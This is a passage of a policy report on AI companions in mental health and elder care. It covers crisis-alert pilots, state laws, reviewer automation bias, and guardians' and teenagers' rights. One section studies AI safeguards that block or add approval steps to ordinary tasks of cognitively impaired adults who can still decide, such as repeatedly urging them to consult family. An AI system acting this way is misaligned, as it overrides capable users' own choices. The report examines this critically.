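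Ten participants, or 8%, triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours and found that none needed a safety call. Five concerned possible self-harm, but the participants had mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack, or a risk factor such as feeling like a burden. Two concerned harm to others and three harm from others, all prompted by hypothetical situations, ordinary conflicts and similar remarks.

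The lack of emergencies is unsurprising, because the researchers excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. That exclusion also means the pilot can't show whether the software would detect someone in danger. It does show that clinicians can review ten alerts promptly. At the same alert rate, a million users would trigger 80,000 alerts in two weeks, which would take about 13,300 hours to review at ten minutes each.

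The team could reduce that load by making the software ignore remarks about being a burden. But Lockman described that belief in people seriously considering suicide, so the software would then probably miss some of the people it is meant to find.

### Crisis protocols in twelve states

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state laws on companion chatbots require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Most make this a condition of offering a chatbot in the state. Several also cover eating disorders, violence towards others or severe emotional crises. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

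The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a companion to give a user who expresses suicidal thoughts the contact details for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. It may refer users under 25 to a youth peer support line instead. If a user continues to express such thoughts, the companion must provide "additional intervention", which the company must design using clinical best practices and expertise. The act doesn't define this intervention or name anyone the company must alert. A company could probably comply by having the companion ask about immediate safety and offer to connect the user to 988, without any person reading the conversation. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

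The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*, in force from July 2027, expressly allows "automated or human mediated" referrals. It requires escalation procedures but doesn't specify what they must involve. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day and each affected user counts as a separate violation.

Colorado may define repeated or severe signs of crisis more precisely. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) takes effect in January 2027, and the state has drafted accompanying rules. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), counts signs of crisis as repeated or severe if they recur throughout a user's interactions or if an evidence-based method shows a heightened risk. Researchers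 must have tested the method's sensitivity (the share of people at risk that it finds) and its specificity (the share of other people it does not flag). The sensitive detector in the invented example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

The draft gives several established screening tools as examples, including one question from a common depression questionnaire. Clinicians validated these tools on people who answered the questions directly. A detector that infers risk from a chat about homework, without the companion asking those questions, would need separate validation.

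Oregon and Georgia also make companies publish how many crisis referrals they issue each year. The count is a poor measure of accuracy, because it rises both when a detector finds more people in danger and when it flags more people who are fine. States could learn more by asking how many alerts a human reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many led to contact with someone who could help.

### A therapist's duty and a company's

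State law often requires a therapist to act when a patient threatens someone else. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman or her parents, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. Other states have since adopted versions of the duty, though some permit a warning without requiring it.

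When a patient is a danger to himself, a therapist's ordinary duty of care may require her to involve his family or arrange a hospital admission.

It is unsettled whether an AI company owes anyone a similar duty. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged her ChatGPT conversations about violence and suspended her account but did not tell the police, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the conversations had not met its threshold for a report, which Lawfare describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Lawsuits filed in California allege that OpenAI's safety experts judged the threat credible more than eight months before the attack and that the company overruled them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*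 (2026).

OpenAI's current alerts might not have helped. The company had not yet launched parental controls when it flagged the account, and Trusted Contact covers suicide but not threats to others.

The KevinMD opinion article *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) argues that OpenAI followed its legal obligations and that governments should decide whether companies have to report. Governments need to set the reporting threshold, because a company that fears lawsuits might otherwise report almost everyone its software flags. But if the allegations are true, the lack of a reporting law is a weak excuse for overruling staff who had already found a credible threat.

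Lawmakers could not simply extend the therapist's duty to companies, because a therapist judges a patient she has met, while a company screens millions of strangers. If the law required a report for every flag, a company using the detector in the invented example would send the police the names of 9,990 harmless people along with 900 dangerous ones. A duty that begins only when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat would be more workable, and would also give companies a reason to record what their reviewers found.

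### When home is not safe

An alert can also put a child in danger. Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father hits him, and his father is the only parent linked to his account. An alert would go only to the father, and OpenAI describes no exception for this situation. The father would not see the conversation, but he might take the boy's phone and demand to know what he had written.

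A therapist or teacher who heard the same thing could speak to the boy's mother or to an aunt he trusts. In the United States, therapists and teachers generally have to report suspected abuse to the authorities.

The boy could unlink the accounts before writing, but OpenAI would notify his father. He can't choose someone else through Trusted Contact, which is only for adults. Another researcher, Canca, told Northeastern Global News that she doubts teenagers would willingly use a chatbot that might report them to their parents. Teenagers with the most to fear at home have the strongest reason to switch to a chatbot that alerts nobody.

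Adults can face the same danger from a violent partner, but Trusted Contact protects them better. A woman can choose her sister instead of her husband, and she gets a warning before any reviewer reads the conversation.

OpenAI could offer teenagers similar protection by letting them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when they link their accounts. Reviewers would alert that person if a conversation suggested that the parent was the danger, and could connect the teenager with a crisis counsellor if neither adult seemed safe. ChatGPT could also warn teenagers before a review, as it does adults, so that they can explain why a parent must not be told. However, a frightened teenager might respond to the warning by closing the chat before anyone has read it.

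## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An alert about a suicidal teenager helps only if the reviewer judges it correctly, and human approval makes an AI draft safe only if the reviewer notices any errors. In recent experiments, mostly with doctors, reviewers often missed errors even when they had time to look and had been trained to expect them.

### Doctors approving AI drafts

The closest test of having humans approve AI messages before they are sent is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty American primary care doctors read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the drafts for sending. Four drafts contained a factual error or left out something important for safety. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor addressed all four,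 though 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

Some errors in such drafts are dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones should make fewer errors, but reviewers then have less reason to stay alert.

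Review works better when mistakes are obvious. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. A garbled drug name is easy to spot, especially for a doctor who was at the appointment. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

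*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two errors that psychologists can make when they use AI. They can follow its wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it did not prompt them (an error of omission). If an AI companion drafts a reply to a man who wants to stop his antidepressant, his therapist might notice that the draft suggests halving the dose, but she is less likely to notice that it is missing a question about whether he has thought of harming himself.

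Staff who can write their own replies don't accept every AI draft. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

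### When researchers plant the errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

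These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the first group didn't get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Both experiments used far more errors than a good system would make, so they help measure how people respond to an error but not how often patients would be harmed.

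Experience only partly protects reviewers from AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A therapist who has approved 200 good drafts in a row has had much longer to build trust than these radiologists.

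### Good advice with the same weakness

Automation bias can occur even where AI helps people overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. For each question, 46 physicians recorded their own answer, saw the system's answer and sources, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

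Citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a clinic shouldn't assume that adding references to a companion's drafts will make its therapists more careful.

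Other studies found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's prediction in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. That figure is low mostly because the system was wrong only 120 times. Twelve of the 32 cases met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, so roughly one in ten wrong predictions misled a pathologist.

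*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell the notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from those they wrote without it, which is evidence that doctors did not simply copy its assessments. It could also mean that some doctors barely used the chatbot's work.

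### What is known about teachers

Evidence on teachers is more limited. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which teachers often passed AI feedback to pupils with little or no change. Like the high approval rate in the LearnLM trial, this doesn't show how many errors reached pupils.

In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received one piece of feedback on a maths learning goal from an expert, a fellow trainee or an AI model. They were poor at guessing the source, and only 36% of those with AI feedback guessed correctly. But when they revised the goal, they used more of the feedback if it was better, whoever they thought had written it. This is mildly encouraging, though the researchers used ordinary feedback and planted no mistakes in it.

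*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot in which the software sometimes gave a grade that didn't match its own comments. Teachers can catch this kind of error, and in the pilot they had to resolve the difference. A wrong grade with a matching wrong comment would be much harder to notice.

### How review can do harm

A reviewer can also spoil good messages. In Google's g-AMIE trial, for example, doctors' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

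Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion drafts 10,000 messages and 100 of them are bad. A reviewer fixes 80 of the bad ones, far better than the doctors in Biro's simulation did. She also spoils 2% of the 9,900 good ones, perhaps by cutting a useful explanation or making a warm reply sound cold. That adds 198 bad messages to the 20 she missed, so patients receive 218, compared with 100 without review.

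She does more harm than good if she spoils more than 80 of the 9,900 good messages, or about 0.8%. If the AI improves until only 10 drafts in 10,000 are bad and she fixes eight of them, that limit falls to eight good messages, or about 0.08%. A reviewer who helped with last year's model may therefore do more harm than good with this year's, even if she is just as careful.

Counting bad messages ignores how serious each error is. Suppose an AI error does ten units of harm and a message the reviewer spoils does one, because the AI's errors include wrong doses while hers are mostly clumsy wording. Without review, the 100 bad messages do 1,000 units of harm. With review, the 20 errors she misses and the 198 messages she spoils do 398. Review therefore reduces harm by about 60%, even though it more than doubles the number of bad messages.

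This holds only if the reviewer catches the serious errors. The last row of the table assumes that 10 of the 100 AI errors are dangerous and do 50 units of harm each, while every other bad message does one unit. She still fixes 80 errors, but only 2 of them are dangerous.

| Invented example | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages sent | 100 | 218 |
| Harm if every AI error is ten times as serious as a spoiled message | 1,000 | 398 |
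| Harm if ten AI errors are dangerous and the reviewer misses eight of them | 590 | 610 |

A service therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many. It could also tell them to correct only what might hurt someone and leave the style alone, so they would spoil fewer good messages. In tutoring, though, this would also prevent useful changes to pace and tone.

### Does a person improve on the AI?

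In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining the two improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made results significantly worse than using the AI alone.

Later medical studies mostly agree that a doctor with AI does not reliably beat AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also described by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials:

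- In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In 2025, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4.
- In 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. They still showed no clear advantage over AI alone.

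Most of these experiments used written cases, in which the AI had all the information the doctor had. They therefore probably underestimate what a parent or therapist who knows the person can add, but they are a better guide to the contribution of a night-shift worker who doesn't know the person.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who relies on AI may also become worse at the work she is supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyn and colleagues of Polish endoscopists. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights growths in the bowel, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani warned that other factors might have influenced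 the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced ones, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced.

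Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. But the less experienced Norwegians were also learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

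Neither study is a close guide to therapy or teaching. Finding a growth is a visual task that takes seconds, and a camera image shows whether something is there. A therapist deciding whether to comfort or challenge a patient may not learn for weeks whether she chose well, so a decline in her judgement would be harder to detect. People can also learn from AI, as tutors did when they borrowed techniques from LearnLM's drafts. To find out which effect is larger, a clinic could have therapists write some replies unaided every month and ask colleagues to rate the replies without knowing when they were written.

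### The case against a human final say

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026) that giving clinicians the final say harms patients if AI is better than clinicians and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. They say AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready to work alone in at least some areas by 2030, and the gap between AI and doctors to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills.

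They cite a 2023 trial in which people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care. They also cite research showing that people, especially experts, often reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion, since one runs the health AI company Curai Health and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence closely, but the meta-analysis independently supports part of their argument.

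For therapy, the most striking evidence comes from Limbic, the company behind the NHS app. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised study of 227 participants. Each had a text session with a licensed therapist, a general AI model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's added software for clinical reasoning. Then 22 expert clinicians, who didn't know who or what had conducted each session, rated the transcripts on a standard scale of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy. Limbic's system scored higher than both the therapists and the general models. The company says 74.3% of its AI sessions scored above the top 10% of human sessions.

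### What the ratings measured

Experts rated Limbic's system as skilful at conducting text sessions, but their ratings don't measure whether its patients recovered faster, and the participants themselves rated the AI and the therapists about equally. Working by text also puts therapists at a greater disadvantage than AI, because they can't see or hear the patient. The study tested only adults, as the children's mental health provider Emora Health points out.

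Limbic analysed recovery among 8,920 people using its app. *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* gives recovery rates of 51.7% among those with the most exposure to Limbic's clinical software and 32.8% among those with less. But this comparison has the same self-selection problem as Limbic's NHS study, and some of these people were also seeing an NHS therapist. No therapist in the randomised study reviewed the AI's replies, so that study can't show whether review would have made them better or worse.

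In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a similar objection to the *JAMA* essay. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed. An AI can therefore do better on each measured step without improving patients' health.

Even if AI care led to better outcomes, the patient or guardian would still have to consent to it. The *JAMA* argument is about clinical skill, but a competent patient can refuse even excellent advice. If trials showed that AI alone gave the best treatment for mild anxiety, an informed adult could still reasonably choose either the AI or a therapist. So a clinic could stop having therapists approve every message and still leave the final decision about treatment to the patient or guardian.

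The head of the American Medical Association told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The best reason for this is accountability, but that is a weak reason to keep a reviewer who makes care worse, and it applies only if she could have prevented the mistake.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the system and its maker.

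Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Such policies can make a flawed system look safe and shift responsibility from the officials and companies who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

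The same could happen with AI companions. Suppose a clinic gives a therapist 300 drafts to approve in an hour, and she misses one that tells a patient to stop his medicine. Her name is on the approval, but the clinic set her workload and the vendor built the model. Illinois would add to the problem by holding her responsible for everything the system produces. epocrates notes that existing liability rules also assume a supervising human, so companies have a legal reason to keep one even if she can do little.

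Removing the reviewer's responsibility altogether would be a mistake, because people may check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A fairer rule would hold her responsible for errors that a careful colleague would have caught in the time available, and the clinic or company responsible for the rest. She would also need the power to refuse additional cases, hold back a message and switch the companion off.

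### Making review work better

Giving reviewers more time helps, but it is not enough by itself. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. A service should therefore set a minimum time per case to limit the damage from hurried review, but should not expect this to eliminate automation bias.

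There is better evidence for warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which again contained planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also AI advice, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that all the models tend to make. A green light on one of those shared mistakes could leave the reviewer less careful than before.

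It can also help if reviewers record their own judgement first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But the physicians in the skin disease study also decided first, and they still abandoned some right answers. Writing a full reply first would lose most of the time AI saves. A therapist could instead write one line before opening a draft, such as "encourage him to take the bus", and then check whether the draft does that.

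A clinic could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch in their normal work by planting test errors. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The clinic could add a few faulty drafts each week and use software to stop any that the reviewer approves from reaching a patient. The tests should include omissions and overly gentle replies, because a reviewer who catches every wrong dose may still miss these. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a therapist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

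Random audits can show how many good messages a reviewer spoils, which planted errors can't. A second professional would compare a random sample of original drafts with the versions sent, including those sent unedited. In the invented example, an audit of 200 messages would find about four that the reviewer had spoiled, but would usually find none of the 20 AI errors she missed, because those are so rare. A clinic therefore needs both methods. There is little direct evidence for either with AI companions, so a clinic should also check whether its reviewers improve after seeing their results.

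If reviewers don't catch the errors, the clinic should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard. It could have reviewers check fewer messages more thoroughly, starting with those about medicines, self-harm or a change of treatment, and tell patients that nobody checks the rest before they are sent.

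## When guardians, clinicians and the person cared for disagree

Careful human review can catch a wrong dose but can't settle a family disagreement. Suppose a 78-year-old man with early dementia wants to keep walking to the shop alone. His daughter wants his AI companion to talk him out of it, and his doctor thinks the exercise does him good. A rule that people make the decisions doesn't specify which of the three the companion should follow. The person being cared for often has the strongest claim to decide.

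### Who has the right to choose

Adults start with the right to decide for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. Capacity means the ability to make a particular decision, and neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a choice that other people think unwise is enough to prove that someone lacks it. American law generally starts from the same presumption. If a man with dementia understands that he might get lost walking to the shop and can weigh that against his wish to go, he may go. He might still lack the capacity to sell his house, which is a harder decision.

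Children gain this right gradually. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, presumes capacity from the age of 16 in its guidance *Making decisions*. A younger child has capacity if she can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The CQC, which regulates health care in England, calls this Gillick competence. A 14-year-old might be able to consent to counselling but not to a risky operation. Parents can't override a competent child's consent to treatment that the doctor considers in her best interests, but her right to refuse treatment is weaker. Outside Scotland, the law on overriding a refusal is complex, and a court may have to decide.

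When someone lacks capacity, another person has to decide for them by one of two standards. Substituted judgement means making the choice the patient would have made, while best interests means choosing what is best for the patient now. Many American states prefer substituted judgement when the patient's wishes are known. England and Wales use best interests but count the patient's past and present wishes as part of it. For children, the GMC's list of considerations includes the views of the child and parents, and which option least restricts the child's future choices.

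Substituted judgement and best interests can lead to different decisions. Suppose a man can no longer weigh the risks of walking alone, but he walked every day for forty years and once told his daughter he would rather get lost than sit indoors. Substituted judgement favours letting him walk, perhaps with a phone that shows his daughter where he is. If he has twice stepped into traffic, it is probably in his best interests to go with someone. His AI companion's records might help, because he may have talked to it about this for years. His own words are much better evidence than the companion's prediction of his wishes, though they may partly reflect what it encouraged him to say.

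### Safeguards that restrict people who can still decide

Software can easily miss these distinctions. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They interviewed 31 of them and asked doctors or relatives about the other 14. The participants used AI for health questions, reminders and memory exercises, and 12 used it for company. The researchers identified five kinds of intervention in these systems.

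| Intervention | Example | A user's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | It listed possible causes of dizziness and suggested a doctor | "Sometimes I just want a general idea" |
| Involving another person | A relative had to confirm a new reminder time by face recognition | Everything seemed to need someone else's approval |
| Keeping the user thinking | It helped a man retrace his steps to find his medicine | Step-by-step questions were exhausting when he was tired |
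| Limiting the relationship | It ended long chats and suggested another activity | Talking to AI was more convenient than talking to people |
| Explaining risks and offering controls | It warned that it was recording the conversation | He didn't understand the warning, and it made him uneasy |

Of the safeguards, involving another person changes decision authority most directly. Doctors liked it because someone accountable checked the AI's advice before the user acted on it. But almost all participants with mild impairment described conflicts between the safeguards and their independence. One man, whose system kept telling him to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the safeguards together had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

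Meng and colleagues conclude that letting caregivers decide can protect people with severe impairment but restrict those who can still decide for themselves. In the case of the man who wanted to change his reminder, for example, requiring a second person's approval might be sensible if the reminder was for a medicine with strict timing, but is hard to justify if it was for lunch.

Complaints were rarer among people with more severe impairment, but this doesn't mean that the safeguards suited them, because caregivers spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment. One caregiver said of a woman in her care, "She just does whatever she's told." A man with moderate impairment said the limits would once have made him angry but were now right for him. The woman may also have been content, or she may have been unable to object, and a company that measures success by caregivers' satisfaction can't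 tell which.

The interviews can't show whether the safeguards prevented any harm, so they don't settle how much protection is worth the loss of independence. The researchers draw on the dignity of risk, the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be free to take reasonable risks. They suggest that systems could relax oversight for users who show sound judgement in minor decisions, and give more direct guidance when a user seems tired or confused, but they have not tested this. Another problem is that software that tightens control when a user answers slowly is in effect judging that person's capacity. It would be safer for the software to suggest that a clinician review the settings with the user.

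### What caregivers would share with a clinician

Caregivers also want some control over what professionals learn about them. For *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 current or former dementia caregivers in the United States, three of them professionals. The participants tried a prototype called CareMirror, which tracks a caregiver's own mood and stress and includes a chatbot. A separate screen for clinicians shows trends and AI-generated observations.

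Participants were generally willing to share information that would help a clinician understand how they were coping, especially if it led to useful support. One wanted the clinician to see the notes beside her mood ratings, because "okay" or "struggling" can mean different things to different people. But participants didn't want the system to share everything automatically. One said he would be less honest with the chatbot if it reported to his doctor, and wanted it to ask permission first. Another suggested setting rules at the start about what clinicians could see. Shi and colleagues propose letting caregivers share a trend, a summary or a particular concern while keeping the rest private.

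Participants wanted a person to interpret the AI's summaries because they feared the AI might misunderstand or invent something that would then enter a medical record, and because they thought problems this personal deserved a human answer. The researchers recommend that caregivers be able to correct a summary before sharing it, and that clinicians be able to distinguish the caregiver's words from the AI's inferences.

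The study is useful for finding concerns but not for estimating how common they are. The quotations about automatic sharing and errors in records come mostly from one former professional caregiver. Participants used the prototype during an hour-long interview. The researchers didn't interview clinicians, who may have no time to respond to what caregivers share. A caregiver who reports that she is exhausted and hears nothing back may be less willing to share again.

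A caregiver's permission to share what she tells a chatbot doesn't settle whether the patient's private information should be shared. If a daughter tells the chatbot that her father has started hitting her, a summary of that conversation contains sensitive information about him. His doctor may need to know, but he should have a chance to give his own account if he can.

### A father asks for the transcript

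Suppose a 15-year-old girl sees a therapist for anxiety and tells the therapist that she got drunk at two parties last month. The therapist sees no immediate danger and keeps this confidential. The girl later tells her AI companion the same thing. Her father, who has noticed that she is withdrawn, asks the company for the transcript.

**The girl** has good reason to object, because the transcript would reveal what she told her therapist in confidence. An expert interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. The GMC's *0–18 years* likewise says that without medical confidentiality, young people may not seek care or may leave out important facts. If her father reads the transcript, she may stop confiding in the therapist too. But she may also underestimate the danger of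 drinking, so her wish for secrecy can't always be decisive.

Her father is responsible for her safety but may have few other ways to learn what is wrong. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared parents' and teenagers' Reddit posts about AI companions and found that emotional support was the use parents were least able to see. Such support leaves no trace outside the conversation, and even a parent who read the chat might see nothing unusual in it.

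Being left out can be very painful for a parent. Medical Protection's *Consent and young people* describes a father who learned of his 15-year-old daughter's pregnancy only when she was admitted to hospital as an emergency. He was angry that her family doctor had known and not told him. The father who asks for the transcript has a strong claim to know whether his daughter is safe and how to help her, but a weaker claim to read other things it might contain, such as her opinion of him or her friends' secrets.

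**The therapist** may not have access to the companion's transcript, but the father can ask for the therapist's own records. What he can get depends on where they live. The table compares a law from the Illinois General Assembly, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 860* (2026) and the GMC's guidance for British doctors, as summarised in MDDUS's *Confidentiality*.

| Place | What the father can get | Main limits |
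|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Her condition, diagnosis, treatment needs and services; sometimes the full record | The girl or therapist can block the full record, but he can ask a court for it |
| Idaho | Her health information, including therapy records | A court order, records of abuse or neglect by him, or a police request while he is under investigation |
| United Kingdom | Her records if she consents, or if she lacks capacity and access is not against her best interests | Doctors should not normally reveal what she said in confidence without her consent |

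In Illinois, the therapist must tell the girl about her father's request, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. Idaho favours parents much more. It generally requires a parent's consent before anyone under 18 can have therapy, and a parent can sue a provider who wrongly refuses access. Amendments that took effect on 31 March 2026 added exceptions to these older rules, including the one for records of abuse or neglect, according to Holland & Hart's *Changes to Idaho's Minor Consent Law* (2026).

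Whether a child's secret must be disclosed can also depend on its subject. Under another Idaho law, in force since July, health workers and teachers must tell parents within 72 hours if a child asks for help with gender transition, including by requesting different pronouns, as Boise State Public Radio's *Gov. Little signs bills on Medicaid, transgender rights and ACHD elections* (2026) reports. Parsons Behle's *Minors, Parents and Providers* advises mental health providers in particular to prepare for the law.

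The federal medical privacy rules known as HIPAA also generally give parents access to their child's medical records. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' 2025 letter to health providers, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records*, lists three exceptions, for care the child could lawfully consent to alone, care a court directed, and care the parent agreed could be confidential. A provider may also refuse access if she reasonably believes it could endanger the child. The letter makes parental access an enforcement priority, though the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* points out that such letters can't change the law.

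To prevent this dispute, a therapist could use the exception for agreed confidentiality by asking the father at the first session to agree in writing to what she will keep private. Idaho's law lists no such exception, so a therapist there should instead warn the girl at the start that her father may be able to read the notes.

**The company** knows the least about the family. It may be unable to tell whether the person asking for the girl's transcripts is her father, or whether a court has limited his contact with her. If the family chose an ordinary consumer app, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, and whether her father can read the transcripts depends on the company's policy and general privacy law. OpenAI, for example, doesn't give parents transcripts. But if a clinic supplied the companion, the transcript may be part of her medical record, which her father might have a right to read.

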